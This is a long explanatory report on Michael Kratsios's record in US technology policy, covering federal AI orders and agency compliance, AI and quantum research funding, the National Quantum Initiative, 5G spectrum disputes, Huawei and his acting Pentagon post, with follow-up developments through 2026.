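On 3 December 2020, Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on federal agencies' own use of AI. It set out nine principles, including that this AI should be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable and regularly monitored. Agencies also had to list how they used AI and publish the list each year, leaving out classified and sensitive uses. The order exempted defence and national security systems. It is less closely tied to Kratsios than the guidance for regulators, but it came from the same White House strategy and placed a more concrete duty on agencies.

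### What the agencies did

Under M-21-06, every agency with power to regulate AI had to send OMB a plan by 17 May 2021 and post it online. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, had to fill in a form with five parts: the laws that let it regulate AI, the information it already collected about AI from companies, the uses of AI it considered most important, the existing rules that held AI back, and any new rules it was planning.

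HHS gave one of the few thorough answers. Engler later wrote that it identified 12 statutes, described information it collected on matters such as AI for genetic sequencing, and listed uses of AI, mostly for detecting illness. Most of this described existing powers and activities, so it is better evidence that HHS had reviewed them than that it had changed how it regulated. The Department of Energy replied only that it "has no information in response" (*Regulations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

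Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University identified 45 requirements in Trump's two AI orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020, then searched public sources for evidence that the government had met each one. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), they reported that they could confirm fewer than 40 percent. Of the agencies they expected to submit plans on regulation, 88 percent had not published one. They also looked for lists of AI uses across as many as 220 agencies. About half of those that should have published a list had not, including some known to use machine learning.

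The method probably understates what agencies did, because some may have acted without publishing anything. That explanation is weaker for the plans and lists, which agencies were supposed to publish. Kratsios was not responsible for most of the failures, since the plans were due four months after he left and the Biden administration had to enforce them. But he and his colleagues finished the guidance so late that they left themselves no time for enforcement.

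### Money and research institutes

In February 2020 the White House pledged to double annual federal spending on AI and quantum research outside defence by fiscal 2022. For AI, this meant raising the $973 million it had requested for fiscal 2020 to nearly $2 billion. It requested about $1.5 billion for fiscal 2021, and agencies spent about that much, according to Stanford's AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics. The figure for fiscal 2022 was about $1.7 billion, which was about three quarters more than the fiscal 2020 request but short of double.

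Kratsios promoted the pledge but did not control the money, since Congress sets spending and Biden was president by fiscal 2022. The pledge also did not mean more money for science in general. The same budget proposed cutting the National Science Foundation (NSF) by about 6 percent, the kind of cut Cantwell had complained about at Kratsios's hearing.

Some of the new money went to the first national AI research institutes. NSF and the Department of Agriculture announced seven in August 2020, with $140 million over five years. Universities led the institutes, which studied subjects such as weather forecasting, education, the design of new molecules and farming. Kratsios helped announce them, but the two agencies ran the competition and paid for them. The institutes may be the most lasting result of the AI strategy in his time, since NSF has added many more under later administrations.

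### Allies and the pandemic

The United States was at first the only G7 country to stay out of the Global Partnership on AI, a Franco-Canadian project to bring governments and experts together. Officials worried that it would duplicate the OECD's work and lead to heavy regulation. They changed their minds in May 2020, and Kratsios announced the decision, arguing that democracies needed to work together against China's use of AI for surveillance and control. He had made a similar argument for the regulatory principles in January, when he said the best answer to authoritarian uses of AI was for America and its partners to remain "the global hubs of innovation".

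During the COVID-19 pandemic, Kratsios used his industry contacts to support research on the virus. In March 2020, OSTP asked several research groups and companies, including the Allen Institute for AI and Microsoft, to gather scientific papers on coronaviruses in a form that computers could analyse. The first release had about 29,000 papers, and Kratsios publicly called on AI researchers to build tools to search them. The collection grew to more than a million papers before it closed in 2022. A week after the first release, the White House announced a consortium that gave COVID-19 researchers free time on supercomputers. IBM and the Department of Energy helped to lead it, and other companies, universities and agencies contributed machines. In both projects, OSTP brought together the partners, who supplied the data and computing power.

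### What lasted, and what changed after 2025

Trump's two first-term AI orders were still in force in 2025. Congress had put much of the first into law through the National AI Initiative Act, passed in the last weeks of Kratsios's term, and later did the same for the yearly list of government AI uses. HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB M-25-21* (2025) still includes a section on that list. OMB does not seem to have withdrawn M-21-06 either. Its 2024 and 2025 AI memoranda are about the government's own AI, which M-21-06 does not cover. The Global Partnership on AI became part of the OECD's work in 2024.

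Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on the first day of his second term and three days later signed another, making it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's AI dominance. The Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* quotes the phrase, which the 2019 order had applied to AI "leadership". The new order required the president's science adviser, now Kratsios, and two other officials to produce an action plan within 180 days. He discussed the finished plan in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). By March 2026 he was the White House's "point person" for turning Trump's AI orders into policy, according to Axios' *Kratsios says Trump AI push won't raise power bills* (2026).

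The search for rules that hold AI back has continued most directly. M-21-06 had asked agencies to list such rules, and in September 2025 OSTP asked the public to do the same. Although Trump had attacked Biden's AI policy, Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) concluded that OMB's two new memoranda on the government's own AI largely kept the earlier strategy of encouraging AI while protecting public trust.

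The federal approach to state AI laws has since become much more aggressive. In 2020, Vought said that agencies could sometimes use their powers against burdensome or inconsistent state laws, but that they should consider not regulating AI where a single national standard was not essential. In December 2025, Trump ordered the government to act against state AI laws through lawsuits, funding limits and federal rules that would override them, according to LexBlog. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws" that it considered too burdensome, according to PBS News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Yvette Clarke, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, called the proposal "Written by Big Tech, for Big Tech", Common Dreams reported.

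Kratsios has also become more hostile to international oversight. In 2020 he took the United States into the Global Partnership, but in September 2025 he told the UN Security Council that his government rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. These positions are compatible, because the partnership could not make binding rules, but their emphasis is very different. Fairness has also become less prominent. It was one of the ten principles of 2020, but the 2025 action plan directed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risks.

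Security concerns have pushed policy the other way. M-21-06 dealt with specialised AI, but by 2026 officials were worried about general models that could find weaknesses in software and help amateurs launch large cyber-attacks. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that told agencies to prioritise defending government computer systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Some supporters of light regulation thought the administration was giving up its principles, and an opinion article in the Washington Examiner accused it of "backing off the light-touch AI approach" merely because the technology had improved. But Kratsios had said in 2020 that some kinds of AI would need heavy scrutiny, and a model that makes large cyber-attacks easier is plausibly one of them.

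## What did he do about quantum research and 5G?

In December 2018 Congress gave OSTP specific duties in quantum research, with money for other agencies to spend. It gave the office no similar duties for 5G, where two other agencies held nearly all the legal power. Kratsios was mostly limited to advising, bringing officials together and speaking for the administration on 5G.

### The quantum law

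Trump signed the National Quantum Initiative Act on 21 December 2018. The Act authorised about $1.2 billion for research over five years, according to AIwire (2020). Its supporters hoped for better sensors, more secure communications and computers that could solve problems ordinary ones cannot. They also worried that a powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects banking and military messages.

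The Act required OSTP to set up a National Quantum Coordination Office to coordinate agencies' programmes day to day. It also gave a legal basis to a committee of agency officials, which OSTP chairs jointly with three research agencies, and required an advisory committee of outside experts. The Department of Energy and NSF each had to create between two and five research centres, and NIST had to form a consortium of companies.

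Scientists and companies had lobbied for such a programme since 2017, and members of both parties on the congressional science committees wrote the bill. The House passed it 348 to 11. In September 2018 the White House also held a quantum summit, where Kratsios spoke, and published a short national strategy covering science, workforce, industry, infrastructure, security and international cooperation. Six years later that strategy was still the basis of federal policy, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Quantum Initiative Supplement to the President's FY 2025 Budget* (2024).

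At his hearing, Kratsios claimed only to have worked with senators to advance the National Quantum Initiative Act. In the résumé he gave the Senate Commerce Committee, he went further and listed the initiative among the programmes whose "development and execution" he oversaw. That is fair for the White House's share of the work, but Congress designed the programme and the research agencies ran most of it. The Act also let OSTP's director, not the CTO, choose the head of the coordination office.

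The office was small. Even in December 2024 it had only a director and four other staff, and relied on people on loan from other agencies. The advisory committee took longer to set up. Trump created it by executive order on 30 August 2019, four weeks after the Senate confirmed Kratsios, but it did not meet until October 2020. The Secretary of Energy appointed its members.

### The centres and the money

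NSF announced its first three quantum institutes in July 2020, with $75 million over five years. A month later the Department of Energy announced five centres with $625 million over five years, each led by a national laboratory: Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Lawrence Berkeley and Oak Ridge. OSTP announced these centres together with the AI institutes, and Kratsios promoted both.

The Department of Energy funded the maximum number of centres the Act allowed, each at the maximum of $25 million a year. NSF gave its institutes about $5 million a year each, half of what the Act allowed for them, and added two more in 2021. The Energy centres have outlasted Kratsios's term, and in November 2025 the department announced another $625 million for them.

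The National Science and Technology Council's supplement gives total federal spending on quantum research, including the Pentagon's. Fiscal 2021 began in October 2020 and was the last federal fiscal year to begin while Kratsios was CTO.

| Fiscal year | Quantum research ($ million) | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 456 | Spent |
| 2020 | 690 | Spent |
| 2021 | 851 | Spent |
| 2022 | 1,041 | Spent |
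| 2023 | 1,036 | Spent |
| 2024 | 1,006 | Approved by Congress |
| 2025 | 998 | Requested by Biden |

Much of the growth went to the new centres, the consortium and other work under the Act. Trump later claimed, in an executive order published in the Federal Register (2026), to have doubled federal investment in the field. By these figures, spending rose 87 percent between fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2021, and was more than double its 2019 level in fiscal 2022, under Biden. Trump's claim may be true if he was counting from an earlier year. The government's 2020 pledge to double quantum spending excluded defence, so these totals can't be used to check whether it was kept.

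Quantum computing gets only part of federal quantum research funding. GAO, Congress's audit office, put that part at about $200 million a year. The rest goes to areas such as sensors, networks and basic physics.

### The quantum law in 2026

The Act's five years of authorised spending ended in 2023, but its sections on coordination and the advisory committee run until December 2029. Congress can keep funding a programme after its authorisation lapses, and it approved about $1 billion for quantum research in fiscal 2024. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Ushering in the New Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026) is therefore only partly right that the Act expired in 2023 and Congress has not renewed it.

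Renewal of the National Quantum Initiative has support from both parties. A Senate bill led by Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, who had questioned Kratsios in 2019, passed the Commerce Committee unanimously on 14 April 2026 (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Led by Young and Cantwell, National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act Unanimously Passes*, 2026). The House Science Committee approved its own bill on 29 April (AIP, *National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act of 2026*, 2026). The two bills differed, and each still needed a vote of its full chamber (Quantum Computing Report, *House Committee Passes Their Version of the U.S. National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization*). Neither seems to have become law by November, when Senator Ben Ray Luján, a sponsor of the Senate bill, was still calling for legislation on the quantum workforce and investment.

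Trump, meanwhile, issued an executive order on 22 June 2026 giving Kratsios, now his science adviser, 180 days, until 19 December, to update the national strategy. Kratsios must also recommend new members for the advisory committee and coordinate an effort to deliver a quantum computer for scientific research to a Department of Energy site. These are more direct powers over quantum policy than he had as CTO. In July he and OMB's director made quantum research a priority for agencies' fiscal 2028 budgets, according to Qui, Willis and Kesselman (2026), in *Quantum Law & Policy Briefing*.

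The main worry has also changed since the 2018 law, which was mostly about research, where the United States is still strong. In November 2026, a commission led by Luján and Young warned that China's strength in manufacturing and supply chains could wear away that lead (Johnson 2026, *The US wants its quantum lead to turn into factories and supply*).

### Who controls the airwaves

5G networks need radio frequencies, which OSTP has no power to assign. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an independent regulator, licenses frequencies to companies, often by auction. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) manages the frequencies that federal agencies use, including the military's. Moving a band from the military to phone companies therefore takes agreement among several agencies, or an order from the president or Congress.

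On 25 October 2018, Trump signed a memorandum ordering a long-term national spectrum strategy. Kratsios "championed" it, according to his Senate questionnaire, and published an article on the White House website the same day titled "America Will Win the Global Race to 5G". But the memorandum gave the main job to the Commerce Secretary, who had 270 days to send the president a strategy. OSTP had to report on how new technologies would affect demand for spectrum and on what wireless research the country needed, and it published both reports in May 2019.

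The strategy was due on 22 July 2019, two days before Kratsios's hearing. No senator at the hearing asked about it, and the Trump administration never published one. In March 2020 the White House released a *National Strategy to Secure 5G*, but it covered protecting networks from spying and sabotage, not who should get which frequencies. The Biden administration released the first national spectrum strategy on 13 November 2023. Kratsios can take some credit for the order and for OSTP's reports. The Commerce Department was mainly responsible for the failure to finish the strategy, though the White House could have pressed it harder.

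### The 24 GHz dispute

Agencies were also fighting in public over frequencies around 24 GHz, which the FCC had already decided to sell for 5G. The auction began in March 2019. Water vapour gives off a faint signal at about 23.8 GHz, which weather satellites measure to help forecast storms. The satellites cannot switch frequencies, because the physics of water determines where the signal occurs. If 5G transmitters leaked too much power into the neighbouring band, the satellites could record it as moisture.

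Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross and NASA Administrator Jim Bridenstine asked the FCC to delay the auction. FCC Chairman Ajit Pai refused, and the sale raised about $2 billion. In May, Neil Jacobs, the acting head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), told a House subcommittee that interference could make forecasts up to 30 percent less accurate, or about as accurate as they were in 1980. Pai replied that the study behind the warning used poor assumptions and ignored the narrow, steerable beams of 5G antennas.

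The argument was largely about the limit on leakage from transmitters, which the FCC had set at −20 decibel watts per 200 MHz. NOAA and NASA wanted a far stricter limit. In November 2019, a world radio conference in Egypt settled on −33 for base stations, which allows about one-twentieth of the leakage the FCC had permitted. The limit tightens to −39, or about one-eightieth, for equipment that enters service from September 2027. Meteorologists still thought these limits were too weak.

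OSTP was well placed to mediate, since its director studied severe storms and Kratsios, its technology chief, promoted 5G. But there is little public evidence that OSTP did much to settle the dispute, or that Kratsios was involved. The FCC set the American rule, and the State Department led the delegation that negotiated the international one.

Senators were also dissatisfied with how the White House was managing 5G. On 18 November 2019, eight of them wrote to Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, asking for a single official to coordinate the policy, according to the IEEE Communications Society's *U.S. Senators call for new 5G policy coordinator in Trump administration*. They were the senior Republicans and Democrats on the Senate's intelligence, armed services, foreign relations and homeland security committees. Kratsios had been CTO for more than three months by then, so the request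 suggests that they did not see him as that coordinator.

### Huawei

Kratsios said more about Huawei after the hearing, in a speech on 7 November 2019 at Web Summit, a large technology conference in Lisbon. He argued that Chinese companies could not be trusted because Chinese law obliges them to cooperate with the country's intelligence services. He urged Europe to "take a stand" with the United States, Waldersee (2019) reported for Reuters in *U.S. official criticizes countries 'opening their arms' to Chinese 5G*. He also accused Huawei of espionage, according to The Hill's *Trump tech chief criticizes Chinese surveillance in first major international remarks*. Huawei has consistently denied spying for China.

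Kratsios faced a difficult audience. Huawei had a large presence at the conference, and someone at the back shouted the name of Edward Snowden, who had exposed mass surveillance by the United States. Business Insider (2019) reported that the crowd applauded. Hungary, Finland and Germany had recently indicated that they would use Huawei's equipment, according to 5Gradar's *Trump advisor urges EU countries to “take a stand” against Huawei 5G*, and Britain had not decided.

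The speech does not seem to have persuaded any government. In January 2020 Britain gave Huawei a limited part in its 5G network. It reversed this decision in July and told carriers to remove the company's 5G equipment by the end of 2027, because new export rules from the US Commerce Department had cut Huawei off from the chips it needed.

The domestic problem was that the rural carriers Kratsios had mentioned to Cantwell had bought cheap Huawei equipment. In November 2019 the FCC barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on Huawei equipment. Congress then addressed the equipment already installed by passing the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which Trump signed on 12 March 2020. The act requires the FCC to list equipment that threatens national security and repay smaller carriers for replacing it.

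The Act authorised $1 billion but did not provide it. In December 2020 Congress appropriated $1.9 billion, close to the FCC's estimate at the time. Carriers then asked for $5.6 billion. The FCC approved costs of about $4.98 billion in 2022 but could at first pay less than 40 percent of each claim, so some carriers delayed the work or left it half done. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, to be repaid from a spectrum auction. The programme was the work of Congress and the FCC, though Kratsios was among the many people who had correctly identified the need for it.

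### A second job at the Pentagon

On 13 July 2020, the Pentagon announced Kratsios as acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering. He remained CTO and did the new job part-time. His predecessor, Mike Griffin, had resigned three days earlier along with his deputy, Lisa Porter.

Kratsios was 33 and had never worked in defence. Thomas (2020), in *Kratsios Steps In After Griffin Resigns as Pentagon R&D Head*, called him an unusual choice to oversee more than $100 billion of research, development and testing, a portfolio that had challenged even experienced people working on it full-time. His predecessor, Griffin, had decades of experience in defence and space and had run NASA, but still clashed repeatedly with other officials and with Congress. Congress took one office away from him and blocked his attempt to end a contract with JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government.

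Mark Esper, the defense secretary, said the department had wanted someone with experience in "identifying and developing new technologies" and in working with industry. Kratsios clearly had the contacts in industry, but the first part of the description was generous, since he had not developed any technology himself. He did have an experienced deputy, Mark Lewis, a former chief scientist of the Air Force.

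Thomas expected 5G to be one of Kratsios's priorities. In April 2020 the FCC had let a company called Ligado build a network on frequencies near those used by GPS, and the Pentagon objected that the signals could disrupt GPS receivers. This put Kratsios in an awkward position, because he now worked for both the White House, which wanted 5G quickly, and the Pentagon, which was fighting a 5G decision. The FCC kept its approval in place for the rest of his term.

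In October 2020 the Pentagon announced $600 million for 5G experiments at five military bases, to test uses such as smart warehouses and sharing frequencies with radar. Kratsios's office ran the programme, but it had begun under Griffin. Kratsios held the post part-time for six months, so he had little chance to start anything large himself.

### The release of military spectrum

On 10 August 2020, the White House and the Pentagon announced that they would open 100 MHz of military spectrum to commercial 5G. Phone companies particularly want mid-range frequencies like these, from 3,450 to 3,550 MHz, because the signals travel fairly far and still carry a lot of data. The military used them for radar, so companies would have to protect some bases and training areas from interference.

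Kratsios helped announce the release, but he had been at the Pentagon for only four weeks. Congress had ordered a study of sharing these and neighbouring frequencies in 2018, and NTIA reported in 2020 that this part of the band was the most promising. The White House and the Pentagon then formed a team in the spring, which took 15 weeks to work out how the military could make room. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, was responsible for the department's spectrum and presented the decision with Kratsios. As CTO, Kratsios worked in the White House, which pushed for a quick answer. He probably deserves more credit here than for the unfinished strategy, though his share is hard to separate from Deasy's.

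The FCC still had to write the rules and hold the sale. Congress set a deadline of the end of 2021, and bidding began that October, nine months after Kratsios left office. The sale raised about $22.5 billion, more than ten times as much as the 24 GHz auction.
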